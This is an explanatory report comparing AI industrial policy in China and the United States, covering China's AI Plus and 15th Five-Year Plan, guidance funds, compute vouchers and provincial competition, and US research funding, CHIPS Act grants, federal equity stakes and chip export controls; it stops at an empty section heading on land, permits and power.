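# AI Policy and State-Directed Development in China and the United States: What the Comparison Shows

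## The two systems and the conclusions people draw from them

China and the United States lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese government writes national plans for AI and directs public money, banks and local officials to support them. The US government funds research, buys AI systems and restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, but private companies and their investors decide most of what gets built. Many commentators treat the two countries as rival models, one directed by the state and one led by the market, and draw lessons about economic policy from how each is doing.

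### Terms

Industrial policy is government action meant to make chosen industries or technologies grow faster than they otherwise would. Both countries practise it. In the CHIPS Act of 2022, for instance, Congress allocated more than $50 billion to the US semiconductor industry, as The Wire China, a magazine on the Chinese economy, notes.

The two systems differ in who makes most of the choices. In state-directed development, government sets the priorities and steers money, firms and institutions towards them. In market-led development, private firms and investors choose most projects, within conditions that government shapes. *China's AI Policies*, an overview with US comparisons, makes much the same distinction. According to the overview, the Chinese state directs investment in infrastructure and research, partly through state-owned enterprises (companies that a central or local government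 owns or controls), while American strategy reflects "an interdependence between the state and private actors".

"State-directed" therefore refers to who sets the priorities, and development can be state-directed even when private firms do most of the work. China's leading model developers are mostly private. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model startled American investors in January 2025, belongs to the hedge fund company High-Flyer. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, trades on the New York Stock Exchange. The US government, meanwhile, holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Yang and Zhang, a management scholar and a law professor, compare the Chinese state to a platform company. The state sets the direction, opens zones for experiments, helps with procurement and coordinates standards. Firms then compete, sometimes so hard that officials step in to curb "excessive competition".

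Accounts differ on how independent those private firms are. Yang and Zhang see "only limited state involvement" in them, while Guo and Xu (2026) write in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* that the Communist Party "even commands private firms". The disagreement matters because DeepSeek's success is evidence for state direction only if the state contributed to it.

The distribution of benefits means how the gains and losses from AI are divided among workers, owners, consumers, regions and government budgets. It is easily confused with diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, but the two are different. Every factory in a province could adopt AI while the owners kept all the savings.

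### Who decides in each country

The Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it leads, often called the Party-state, govern China. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the main national AI plans. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, drafts the national economic plan, called the Five-Year Plan, which the legislature then passes. When the newest plan came out, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) quoted Peng Shicheng, an NDRC planning official, on how the government expects to meet its targets. The plan makes the Party's role explicit. In EUCLERA's English translation, *The Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the part on implementation opens with a chapter on the "centralized and unified leadership" of the Party's Central Committee.

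Ministries and other central agencies handle specific parts of AI policy. Yang and Zhang report that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is working on a nationwide computing grid, and that the National Data Bureau has issued guidelines on training data. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content, including chatbot output.

Much of China's government support for industry comes from provinces and cities. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the local share at 80 percent. Rapley (2025), an economic historian, describes provincial governments steering resources to local firms as they compete to meet national growth targets. "State-directed" development is therefore directed by many officials, whose interests sometimes conflict. The Wire China makes this point against American admirers of Chinese planning, arguing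 that Beijing, too, struggles to write and carry out coherent strategies for its critical industries.

The United States has no counterpart to the NDRC and no national economic plan. The president sets policy for the executive branch, often through executive orders, which a successor can revoke. Congress passes statutes and controls spending. Federal agencies handle the details. The Commerce Department, for example, administers export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which leads federal work on standards for AI agents. States can pass their own laws, as California and New York have done on the safety of the most advanced models. A state that regulates AI may be acting against the White House's wishes, whereas a Chinese province that backs a local AI firm is usually pursuing a target set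 by Beijing.

### From 2017 to 2026

China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in 2017, aiming to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes the period from then until early 2020 as one of ambitious goals, substantial investment and minimal regulation. The Obama administration had issued a federal AI research strategy in October 2016, and President Trump launched an American AI Initiative by executive order in February 2019. Congress then passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now codified at *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and a year later Biden signed an order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Chinese leaders had launched AI Plus, a national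 programme for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, at the Central Economic Work Conference in December 2024, according to a second Carnegie Endowment (2025) study. The State Council's detailed plan followed in August 2025, a month after the White House's own AI Action Plan. In December 2025 Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025), on a national policy framework for AI, to shield companies from differing state laws. China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, covering 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026, with a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to support AI and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Trump proposed a national legislative framework for AI the same month and signed another order in June, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced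 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In September the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on superintelligence, with a first meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

China's 15th Five-Year Plan is the first since US chip controls began and the current kind of AI became popular, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan mentions AI 52 times, five times as often as the previous plan, according to VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026). The plan also has a chapter devoted to computing power.

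The two countries also seem to want different things from AI. American companies and officials talk a lot about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at most mental tasks. Chinese developers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, compete more on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* warns that Americans judge the contest by their own criteria, which are model benchmarks, data centres and the time left until AGI. This makes it harder to say which system is more efficient, since the two may have different goals.

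### Five conclusions

Commentators draw at least five conclusions from the contrast. Perhaps the most popular is that state direction must be more efficient, because China nearly matches the United States for far less money. The American political strategist Trent (2025) argued this within days of DeepSeek's breakthrough in *Why DeepSeek's Surprise Breakthrough Shouldn't Have Come as a Surprise*, comparing DeepSeek's reported spending of $5.6 million with "Meta's tens of billions" and calling such Chinese advances "the inevitable result of a system that works". In *China's DeepSeek AI reveals advantages of socialism*, the socialist writer East credited central planning, but also reported that DeepSeek had not released the full cost of training its R1 model and attributed some of the savings to the American chip embargo. Newer sources support the premise. VandeHei puts China about half a year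 behind "on a fraction of the investment", and Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' leading models in March. Trent and East go further and infer from the premise that state planning works better.

Cheng Shi and Xu Jie, economists at the state-owned Chinese bank ICBC International, make a related but different argument from Trent's in Yicai's *China Has Advantages in Energy, Talent, and System in AI Era* (2026). They argue that markets alone will supply too little money for AI, because it needs heavy investment for a long time and benefits people other than the investor. China's policy banks, industrial funds and guidance funds (funds that a government body sets up to draw other capital into priority industries) can, in their view, make up the shortfall with "patient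 capital". China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* translates part of a longer essay in which Cheng adds a historical argument. He writes that capital markets and property rights gave Britain its advantage in the age of steam, that scientific research and the corporate system gave America its advantage in the age of electricity, and that the age of AI will reward a "highly organised innovation system". Trent says that the Chinese system needs less money, while Cheng says that it can raise more than a market would. Low Chinese spending therefore supports Trent's claim and, if anything, counts slightly against Cheng's.

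Other writers see mostly waste in the same system and conclude that state direction fails. Guo and Xu accept that a Party-state can mobilise enormous resources and produce "shining stars like DeepSeek", as the Soviet Union produced Sputnik. But they argue that an industrial revolution requires a long series of innovations that build on one another, as well as customers able to pay for them, and they think China lacks both. Officials funnel capital into state-directed projects, and borrowers face soft budget constraints, meaning that they expect a rescue if they lose money, so losses do not stop them. The results are overcapacity and debt, while state control of key resources holds down household income and therefore demand.

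Much of the vivid evidence for this view comes from other industries. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to lots full of abandoned electric cars and quotes a description of China's car industry as "a monument to the pitfalls of industrial policy". For AI itself, ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years. Many Chinese financiers see this as a sign of a bubble, but ChinaTalk thinks it more likely that industrial policy is working as officials intended. Yang and Zhang accept that the Chinese approach risks misguided investment and chronic overcapacity, but they don't consider thin profits a failure. They point out that China controls more than 80% of the solar-panel supply chain even though many of its solar firms are struggling financially. The disagreement is partly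 about whether to judge industrial policy by firms' returns or by the country's position.

Feng, a law professor at Tsinghua University, made an early and radical case that state direction shares AI's benefits more widely in *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism* (2018). Feng argued that AI under market forces would lead to mass unemployment and a "super-rich oligopoly of data billionaires", while China's socialist market economy could use the gains to benefit the whole population. Feng's remedy goes well beyond present Chinese policy, since it would bar private companies from exclusive ownership of the most advanced AI.

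Official and semi-official Chinese writers now put the claim more mildly and tie it to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. China Daily's *AI development should be innovative, inclusive and cooperative, not zero-sum* (2026) contrasts these with the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it says keep the benefits of AI within a handful of companies. In a Chinese-language roundtable, *以开源AI之“水”促世界共享智能红利*, Li, Zhang and Wang borrow a comparison from the press in which Americans treat AI as oil, to drill for and own, and the Chinese treat it as water, which should flow everywhere. *China champions global AI cooperation while US pushes for dominance* (Li and Li, 2025) is mainly about poorer countries' access to the technology. Among Western writers, Rapley takes a similar position, writing that the benefits of American AI seem to go to "oligarchs alone"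 while China spreads affordable products through its economy. Feng writes the most about incomes, while the others write mainly about access, which is closer to diffusion than to distribution.

People also draw opposite conclusions from the contrast about whether the United States can regulate AI without losing its lead. Field, a fellow at the Pinsker Centre, a British foreign policy think tank, argues that the race with China is about global power and that America could lose its lead, so Congress "should refrain from passing measures that hinder progress through regulation". Trump's order of December 2025 similarly opens by referring to the previous administration's "attempt to paralyze this industry". The legal scholarship that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) draws together describes this pattern, in which fear of losing a technological contest leads people to treat regulation as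 a threat to national security. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American fear to China's 2017 plan and suggests that it rests on a misreading of Chinese priorities.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) provides the main evidence for the other side. When China's rules on generative AI took effect in mid-2023, its best models were far behind the American ones, and some companies had looked at the requirements and left the field. The gap seemed likely to widen, but it narrowed, and by early 2025 DeepSeek's V3 model was shaking confidence in Silicon Valley. People on this side infer that if China's industry could catch up under heavy regulation, the lightly regulated American industry can tolerate a few rules while it leads. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends American safety bills more directly.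 It proposes staying ahead by keeping the advantage in computing power, protecting secrets from espionage and competing hard on applications.

The last conclusion is that the United States should copy Chinese methods. Trent wants a national strategy to rebuild industry, with public investment tied to measurable outcomes. Others would borrow China's emphasis on everyday use. CSIS reports that Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan and Kevin Frazier, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, want American policy to mirror China's more closely by turning innovation into practical applications. Georgetown Law's *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* has a section headed "America's Need for a Similar Approach". Brookings makes a narrower proposal of grants and subsidised computing power for American open models.

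This advice depends on the earlier conclusions, since there is little reason to copy methods that do not work. It also assumes that what works under a Party-state with five-year plans would work in a country where Congress, the states and the next president can each undo a policy. Trent replies that the methods were originally American. The transcontinental railroad, rural electrification and the Apollo programme all came from public planning, and in Trent's account China adopted methods that the United States had abandoned.

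## What the Chinese state directs and how

The AI Plus plan of August 2025 and the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 set the current direction of Chinese AI policy. The Foundation for American Innovation summarises the AI Plus targets as 70 percent integration of AI with six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It isn't obvious how to measure "integration", so officials will have some freedom in deciding whether they have met the targets.

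The 15th Five-Year Plan commits the government to carrying out AI Plus in full and aims to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications". It also lists ten "new industry tracks" for special support, including integrated circuits, brain-computer interfaces and embodied intelligence (AI in physical machines such as humanoid robots). In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) point out that the 14th plan put self-reliance in science and technology first among its goals, while the 15th puts a modern industrial system first and treats science and technology largely as a means to it.

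Ministries turn these goals into more detailed lists. In January 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies issued a plan for AI in manufacturing. They want three to five general-purpose industrial models in use by 2027, along with 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects in sectors such as steel, cars and pharmaceuticals. The Foundation for American Innovation advises reading the numbers as signs of Beijing's priorities, since local officials work out the details.

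### Humanoid robots, from guideline to firm

Robotics has been a favoured industry since Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015. Humanoid robots became a priority in their own right in November 2023, when the industry ministry published national guidelines that designated them a potentially disruptive technology. According to ChinaTalk, provinces and cities then wrote their own humanoid robot plans and set up local funds to accompany them, private investors also put money in, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market.

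The cities built on their existing industries. Shanghai, with its car and chip factories, hosts a joint national and local innovation centre for humanoid robots. Shenzhen, which has more than 57,000 robotics-related businesses, published an action plan for embodied AI.

The Hangzhou company Unitree Robotics is an example of how this affected a firm. It started in 2016, raised a modest first round and stayed fairly obscure for several years. Soon after the guidelines came out, it raised nearly 1 billion yuan ($147 million) from Shenzhen Capital Group, the state-backed China Internet Investment Fund and private investors such as Meituan. Its shareholders later included a Beijing robotics fund, a Shanghai technology fund, Tencent, Alibaba and Geely. Its robots danced on state television's Spring Festival Gala in 2025. It then filed to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, which opened in 2019 for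 technology companies and accepts firms that have not yet made a profit.

*Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) describes how favoured Chinese firms can get preferential access to land, data, energy and raw materials as well as capital. Officials also encourage small suppliers to work with large manufacturers and research institutes. In March 2026 the industry ministry set up a standards committee for humanoid robots and released the first national standards for the whole industry. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which lists embodied intelligence among its ten tracks, came out the same month, when the boom was already two years old.

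The timing fits ChinaTalk's account, in which investors consider a field safe to invest in once Beijing signals that it is a priority. Leia Wang, who wrote the article, also spent several weeks interviewing Chinese investors and start-up employees. But Unitree had been building robots for seven years before the guidelines, and American companies were raising money for humanoids in the same period without government direction. Some of the Chinese investment would probably have come anyway. Wang is confident that state funding pushed the field further than it would otherwise have gone. That seems plausible, though we can't tell how much further from the sequence of events.

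### Five channels of support

DiPippo and colleagues sort 18 instruments of Chinese industrial policy into five channels: fiscal, financial, real economy, Party-firm and overseas. All five channels reach AI companies.

The fiscal channel covers subsidies, tax relief, research funding, talent programmes and government purchasing. The main tax break for innovation is a research deduction, which since 2023 has let any qualifying firm subtract twice its research spending from its taxable income. At the standard corporate tax rate of 25 percent, a million yuan of research cuts the tax bill by 500,000 yuan, compared with 250,000 under an ordinary deduction. Recognised high-technology firms also pay a lower rate of 15 percent, and chip and software firms get tax holidays lasting several years. These tax breaks do little at first for start-ups with no taxable profits.

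Compute vouchers help such firms more directly. An AI company rents computing power from a data centre, and the local government pays part of the bill, typically 30 to 60 percent, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The planning agency, the NDRC, encouraged vouchers in December 2023, and many cities now issue them. Beijing's city government refunds 40 percent of the cost if the chips are Chinese and 30 percent if foreign, so the voucher also promotes domestic chips.

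State agencies also have to buy operating systems, databases and servers that meet "secure and controllable" standards, which steers them away from foreign suppliers. Under rules from September 2025, domestic goods get a 20 percent price advantage when agencies compare bids.

The Chinese state steers money to AI through investment funds, directed bank lending and stock market rules. In January 2025 the industry and finance ministries set up a 60 billion yuan National AI Industry Investment Fund, aimed at young companies working on anything from chips and data to autonomous vehicles. The same month, the Bank of China announced plans to provide the AI industry with 1 trillion yuan of funding. DiPippo and colleagues judge, however, that bank credit works best for expanding factories and replacing equipment, and poorly for long and uncertain research.

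The RAND study uses "real economy" to mean physical inputs such as land and electricity, along with industrial parks and rules on foreign investment. Chinese AI chips need more electricity, and Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut power costs for data centres that use them. Industrial parks offer shared facilities where companies can test a product before mass-producing it. In Wuhan's East Lake zone, for example, one operator provides pilot testing, on-site laboratories, and advice on policy and patents.

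The Party-state influences both state-owned and private companies through the Party-firm channel. State-owned enterprises such as China Telecom and China Mobile build data centres. In private companies, the Party relies partly on its own branches, which a survey found in half of private firms by 2018, and partly on "golden shares". These are stakes of 1 to 2 percent with special rights, including vetoes, board seats and control over content licences. State bodies hold them in ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Weibo.

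Golden shares give some support to Guo and Xu's claim that the Party commands private firms. But a veto is mainly useful for blocking decisions, and would do little to help officials get a company's engineers to build a better model. How hard the Party presses also varies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle between control and growth that depends on how Chinese leaders see the country's technological and economic position. Regulators fined and restructured the big internet platforms from 2020 to 2022, and in April 2025 the legislature passed a law promising private companies equal treatment.

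The overseas channel includes the Digital Silk Road, under which Chinese companies build telecoms networks, cloud services and data centres abroad with state support while promoting Chinese technical standards. It also includes controls on money and technology leaving China. Since July 2026, the government has run formal security reviews of outbound investments and restricted the technology, services and data that companies may take abroad.

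### From spending to mandates

According to DiPippo and colleagues, the balance among these tools is shifting. Direct subsidies reported by Chinese listed companies rose from about 80 billion yuan in 2013 to about 240 billion in 2022, then fell to about 182 billion in 2025. Government procurement fell from 4.1 percent of GDP in 2016 to 2.5 percent in 2024. The main reason is that local governments are short of money. They had depended on selling land to property developers, and those sales collapsed after Beijing restricted developers' borrowing in 2020.

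Officials increasingly issue requirements instead of spending money. For instance, state-owned enterprises must consider newly developed domestic machines on equal terms with established products, and a subsidised insurance scheme covers some of the risk. If a domestic product costs more or works less well, the buyer absorbs most of the difference, which never appears in the government budget as support for industry. DiPippo and colleagues do not settle whether this makes policy more efficient or just adds "unfunded obligations".

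Company accounts document the fall in subsidies fairly well, although they cover listed firms, which produce only about 9 percent of China's value added. The evidence for the growth of mandates is weaker. It comes mainly from the rules themselves, and nobody has a good figure for what the mandates cost. Tax breaks for listed firms have also shrunk since 2022, partly because profits fell, so they haven't simply replaced subsidies.

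Business groups describe a similar trend. The US-China Business Council's *China's Industrial Policy in the 15th Five-Year Plan* calls state support "harder to quantify yet more entrenched", and Rhodium Group's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy* (2026) describes Beijing as tightening its control over resources as growth slows. Rhodium wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, and both organisations' readers compete with Chinese firms, so they have some reason to stress hidden support, but their reading agrees with RAND's. If it is right, a comparison that counts only public money will understate the cost of Chinese AI.

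### How a guidance fund works

Guidance funds are supposed to supply patient capital, meaning money that can wait many years for a return. ChinaTalk explains why they often don't.

The money usually passes through several layers of funds. In 2025 the NDRC and the finance ministry launched a 100 billion yuan national venture capital guidance fund. It put money into three regional funds, one each for the Beijing area, the Shanghai area and the Pearl River Delta. The regional funds in turn finance smaller funds, typically under private managers, who choose the companies. Each layer is meant to attract other investors, so that the original 100 billion yuan eventually brings in a trillion. This arrangement gives the government the managers' expertise, but also partners who want their money back sooner than it does.

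Local governments attach their own conditions to funding. The most common is a reinvestment requirement, which obliges a company that takes the money to bring some business to the local economy. DiPippo and colleagues describe a stricter version in which local funds must invest within their own territory, even if the best companies are elsewhere. Unitree, a Hangzhou firm partly owned by Beijing and Shanghai funds, would fit the looser version. The officials involved change posts every three to five years and want results before their next review. A company may end up opening a local office or production line when it would rather spend the money on research.

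Private fund managers protect themselves with redemption clauses, which oblige a company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target for revenue, valuation or a stock market listing. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain one, ChinaTalk reports, and the founder is personally liable in about two-thirds of cases. Investors have been pursuing founders' personal assets, and founders who can't pay can end up on a national blacklist of debtors. Under guidance from the Supreme People's Court, investors now have only six months to demand a buyback after a company misses its target, so a manager who gives the company another year risks losing the claim.

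Suppose a robot start-up takes 50 million yuan in 2026 and promises to list by 2030 or buy the stake back at 8 percent interest a year. If it hasn't listed by then, it owes 68 million yuan. The official who supported the deal will probably have moved on by 2031. The smaller fund has to repay its own investors by about 2033, since DiPippo and colleagues put the typical life of a guidance fund at six or seven years. The national fund, with a nominal horizon of 15 to 20 years, can wait until the 2040s. The founder has to plan around the earliest of these dates, which is four years away, although many companies in difficult technologies need 12 to 15 years.

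The state is only partly responsible for this. Redemption clauses are common across Chinese venture capital, and ChinaTalk attributes their spread to the short lives of Chinese funds and a shortage of stock market listings. But foreign investors have largely left, and state-owned capital made up 82 percent of new contributions to venture funds in 2024. Much of the impatience that founders face therefore comes from private managers investing public money.

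Beijing knows about the problem, and in January 2025 it issued guidelines telling governments not to judge a fund on one failed project or one bad year. The guidelines also allow managers who followed the rules to avoid liability for losses. Shanghai has a 10 billion yuan fund for future industries with a 15-year horizon. In January 2026, four ministries and agencies added yearly evaluations and lists of what guidance funds may and may not invest in. DiPippo and colleagues doubt that tighter oversight will be enough, because short fund lives and territorial limits are part of the funds' design. The yearly evaluations could also undermine the patience that the 2025 guidelines call for, if managers worry more about passing them than about backing good companies.

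### Beijing and the provinces

Beijing depends on local officials for nearly everything described above. It has strengthened its control at the top by creating Party commissions for science and finance, but local planning and industry departments still answer mainly to their provincial or city governments. These departments roughly follow Beijing's priorities because officials win promotion by producing visible results in industries that Beijing has marked as important, and because a province that wants money from a national fund usually has to put up some of its own.

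Provinces compete, often by copying one another. Compute vouchers spread from city to city this way, and cities then began to outbid each other. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million. Xi Jinping complained about the copying in July 2025. He said that officials proposing projects always mention AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?" His complaint was fair, but his own government contributes to the problem, because AI Plus is a national programme and officials who ignored it would risk harming their careers.

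The plan for siting data centres shows both what Beijing can arrange and the limits of its control. Under "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which the NDRC launched in 2022, data centres in the energy-rich west are supposed to do computing for the crowded coast. The plan designates eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province in the southwest, has almost no AI research, but it has hydroelectric power, a mild climate and stable ground. It now has more than fifty data centres. In one development zone, the local power company built five substations and 130 dedicated transmission lines to serve them. Even so, the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that Guizhou's AI computing capacity is about a quarter of that of a single site in Memphis run by the American company xAI.

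Other places made their own plans. Developers proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west, according to ChinaTalk. Some later stood largely idle, and the NDRC has since made approval harder to get.

It is also unclear how much the plan contributed to Guizhou's data-centre growth. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the scheme as central planning that forced western provinces to specialise, but later in the same essay it says that the provinces with useful specialities got no instructions from Beijing and followed their natural advantages. Both could be partly true, since cheap hydropower made Guizhou an obvious place for data centres and the national plan may have brought in customers and power lines sooner.

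Beijing is now trying to limit local competition. The 15th Five-Year Plan makes a "unified national market" a core goal, with common rules for procurement and competition in every province. In March 2026 the State Council announced a list of subsidies that local governments may not offer. Limiting competition could also slow industrial progress. DiPippo and colleagues argue that local competition, though wasteful, has been a main source of China's rapid industrial progress, and they cite research suggesting that centralisation under Xi has increased obedience but reduced local experimentation.

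### What private firms did on their own

DeepSeek does not fit this system well. Its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, chose to build language models and paid for the work. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, does reward AI companies, but its incentives favored industrial products over open models. By mid-2024 the city was paying 1 million yuan (about $140,000) to a company that made its model open source, and five times as much for AI products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. Both sums are small even beside the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported spending.

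The leading developers' goals also differ from the government's. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI, which matters less to Chinese policymakers than efficiency and practical use. The heads of two other developers, Moonshot and Zhipu, have called AGI their mission. Chinese labs do work hard on efficiency, as the government would like, but they would have had to economise regardless of its plans, since Brookings attributes their efforts partly to a shortage of computing power and capital.

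The state has also tried to organise model-building more directly. Peng Cheng Lab, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, leads one of several efforts to pool scarce computing power and bring together companies and researchers to train large models. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes this as part of a "whole-of-nation" approach. However, private companies built the models that changed foreign opinion of Chinese AI.

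Those companies still benefited from things the state had paid for. University enrolment in China grew more than fivefold after 1999, and Zhejiang University supplies much of Hangzhou's technical talent. In *Full Stack*, an earlier RAND study specifically on AI, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) expect Chinese policy to speed up progress by supporting research, talent, subsidised computing and applications. They think the state has allocated AI chips wastefully, and they attribute the industry's growth mostly to private firms, with the state helping. That seems true of DeepSeek too. The government helped create the conditions for its work, but there is little sign that it chose the project.

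Plans are good evidence of what officials intended but weak evidence of what they achieved. DiPippo and colleagues cite a study by Fang, Li and Lu, who used a language model to sort about 3 million Chinese government documents from 2000 to 2022 and classed some 770,000 as industrial policy. With so many documents, some plan will have called for almost any Chinese success, and for many ventures that failed. Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker in an industry that Beijing had favoured for years, collapsed after receiving large state investments. The November 2023 guidelines and a count of 150 robot manufacturers also don't show how many of those manufacturers would have started up without the guidelines.

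## What the US government directs and how

The closest American counterpart to AI Plus is America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions for federal agencies, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Trump signed three accompanying executive orders, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists as covering data centres, exports and government procurement. Unlike AI Plus, the plan has no adoption targets, and governors and mayors are not promoted for carrying it out. It also came with no fund. Much of the plan aims to remove rules that the White House thinks slow companies down.

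"Market-led" describes the plan better than it describes US policy as a whole. Federal agencies also pay for research, buy AI systems, own shares in chip companies and decide which foreigners may buy American chips. Most of these powers are older than the plan and would remain if it were withdrawn.

### Research and purchasing

Federal agencies have paid for AI research since the 1960s, and some direct it more closely than others. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university computer science, officials pick broad fields, scientists propose projects and outside experts rank the proposals. At DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, programme managers pick the problem. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed about 140 miles of desert fastest. The best vehicle travelled just over seven miles. The following year five vehicles finished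 a similar course, and Stanford's car won $2 million. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started Google's self-driving project.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is more centralised. The Department of Energy leads it and is supposed to use the national laboratories' supercomputers and data to speed up scientific discovery with AI. China has built more public computing. Stanford HAI counts 41 public or public-private AI supercomputers in North America by 2025 and 85 in China.

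The government is also a customer. Since December 2022 the Pentagon has bought cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as needed, under a framework with a $9 billion ceiling. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and similar ones with Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month later the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, obtained ChatGPT and Anthropic's model Claude at $1 per agency for a year. The companies presumably expected to make money later, since an agency that builds its work around a model will probably keep paying for it.

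### Chips, from grants to shares

The CHIPS Act gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidise chip factories. Congress added a tax credit worth 25 percent of the cost of a plant, which it raised to 35 percent in 2025. Companies apply for grants, negotiate the awards and receive the money in instalments as they meet milestones. The Biden administration barred recipients from expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and required companies with large awards to share some of their profits if they earned far more than forecast. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, won $6.6 billion for its Arizona plants, and Intel won $7.9 billion.

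In August 2025 the Trump administration changed the terms of $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, mostly under the CHIPS Act, releasing the money in return for 433.3 million shares, a 9.9 percent stake. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reviews the filings. The government has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. About a third of the shares stay in escrow until Intel meets milestones under a Pentagon chip programme. Intel also gave the government a warrant to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its factory business falls below 51 percent, which makes selling the factories expensive.

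The Intel deal made the government the company's largest shareholder, but it also removed the profit-sharing and repayment conditions on an earlier $2.2 billion in grants, so the government lost some of its leverage over the company. China's golden shares, by contrast, combine a tiny stake with a veto. The US government has a golden share in U.S. Steel, but not in Intel.

The investment has gained value so far, and the government's shares were worth $42 billion by July 2026. But federal budget rules treat the purchase as spending and provide almost no way to record the gain.

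The government also took stakes in other companies. Roytburg put the total in July at $26.7 billion across 30 deals, including one with the rare-earth miner MP Materials and nine quantum computing deals that the Commerce Department announced in one week. Some of those nine were closer to preliminary terms than to signed contracts. Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies* that, at the end of that month, the department planned to demand equity from seven more companies in return for technology funding. By 19 November, the government held stakes in 40 companies, according to Klaassen (2026) in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*.

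The Development Finance Corporation is the only agency holding these stakes that has clear legal authority to own equity, and Congress created it to finance projects abroad. Klaassen calls the stakes "bids for control". That seems too strong a description of the Intel deal's written terms, though officials may have influence that isn't in the contract.

### Export controls and tariffs

Export controls work through licences. The Commerce Department sets technical thresholds for chips, and anyone who wants to sell a chip above the threshold to China has to apply for a licence. The rules also cover chips made in foreign factories with American tools or software, which nearly all advanced factories use. The department can also put a company on its Entity List, as it did with the Chinese telecoms and chip company Huawei in 2019. Suppliers then need a licence to sell that company almost any American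 technology.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has repeatedly adapted its products to US export-control thresholds. The October 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept the power, slowed the connection and sold the modified chip in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the test for connection speed, so the rule covered the H800 too, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well.

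The US government then began to charge for permission to sell advanced chips to China. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25 percent share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so lawyers questioned whether the government could collect the money. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips, with exemptions for those bound for American data centres. The tariff applies to chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, which gives the government another way to collect a share. The Cato Institute (2026) objects in principle to "trading export permissions for revenue" because it thinks markets need general rules instead of bargains with individual companies.

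Tariffs can also push companies to invest. In August 2025 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imported chips but promised to exempt companies building factories in the United States. Like Chinese mandates, such a threat can influence where a company builds without government spending.

### Land, permits and power

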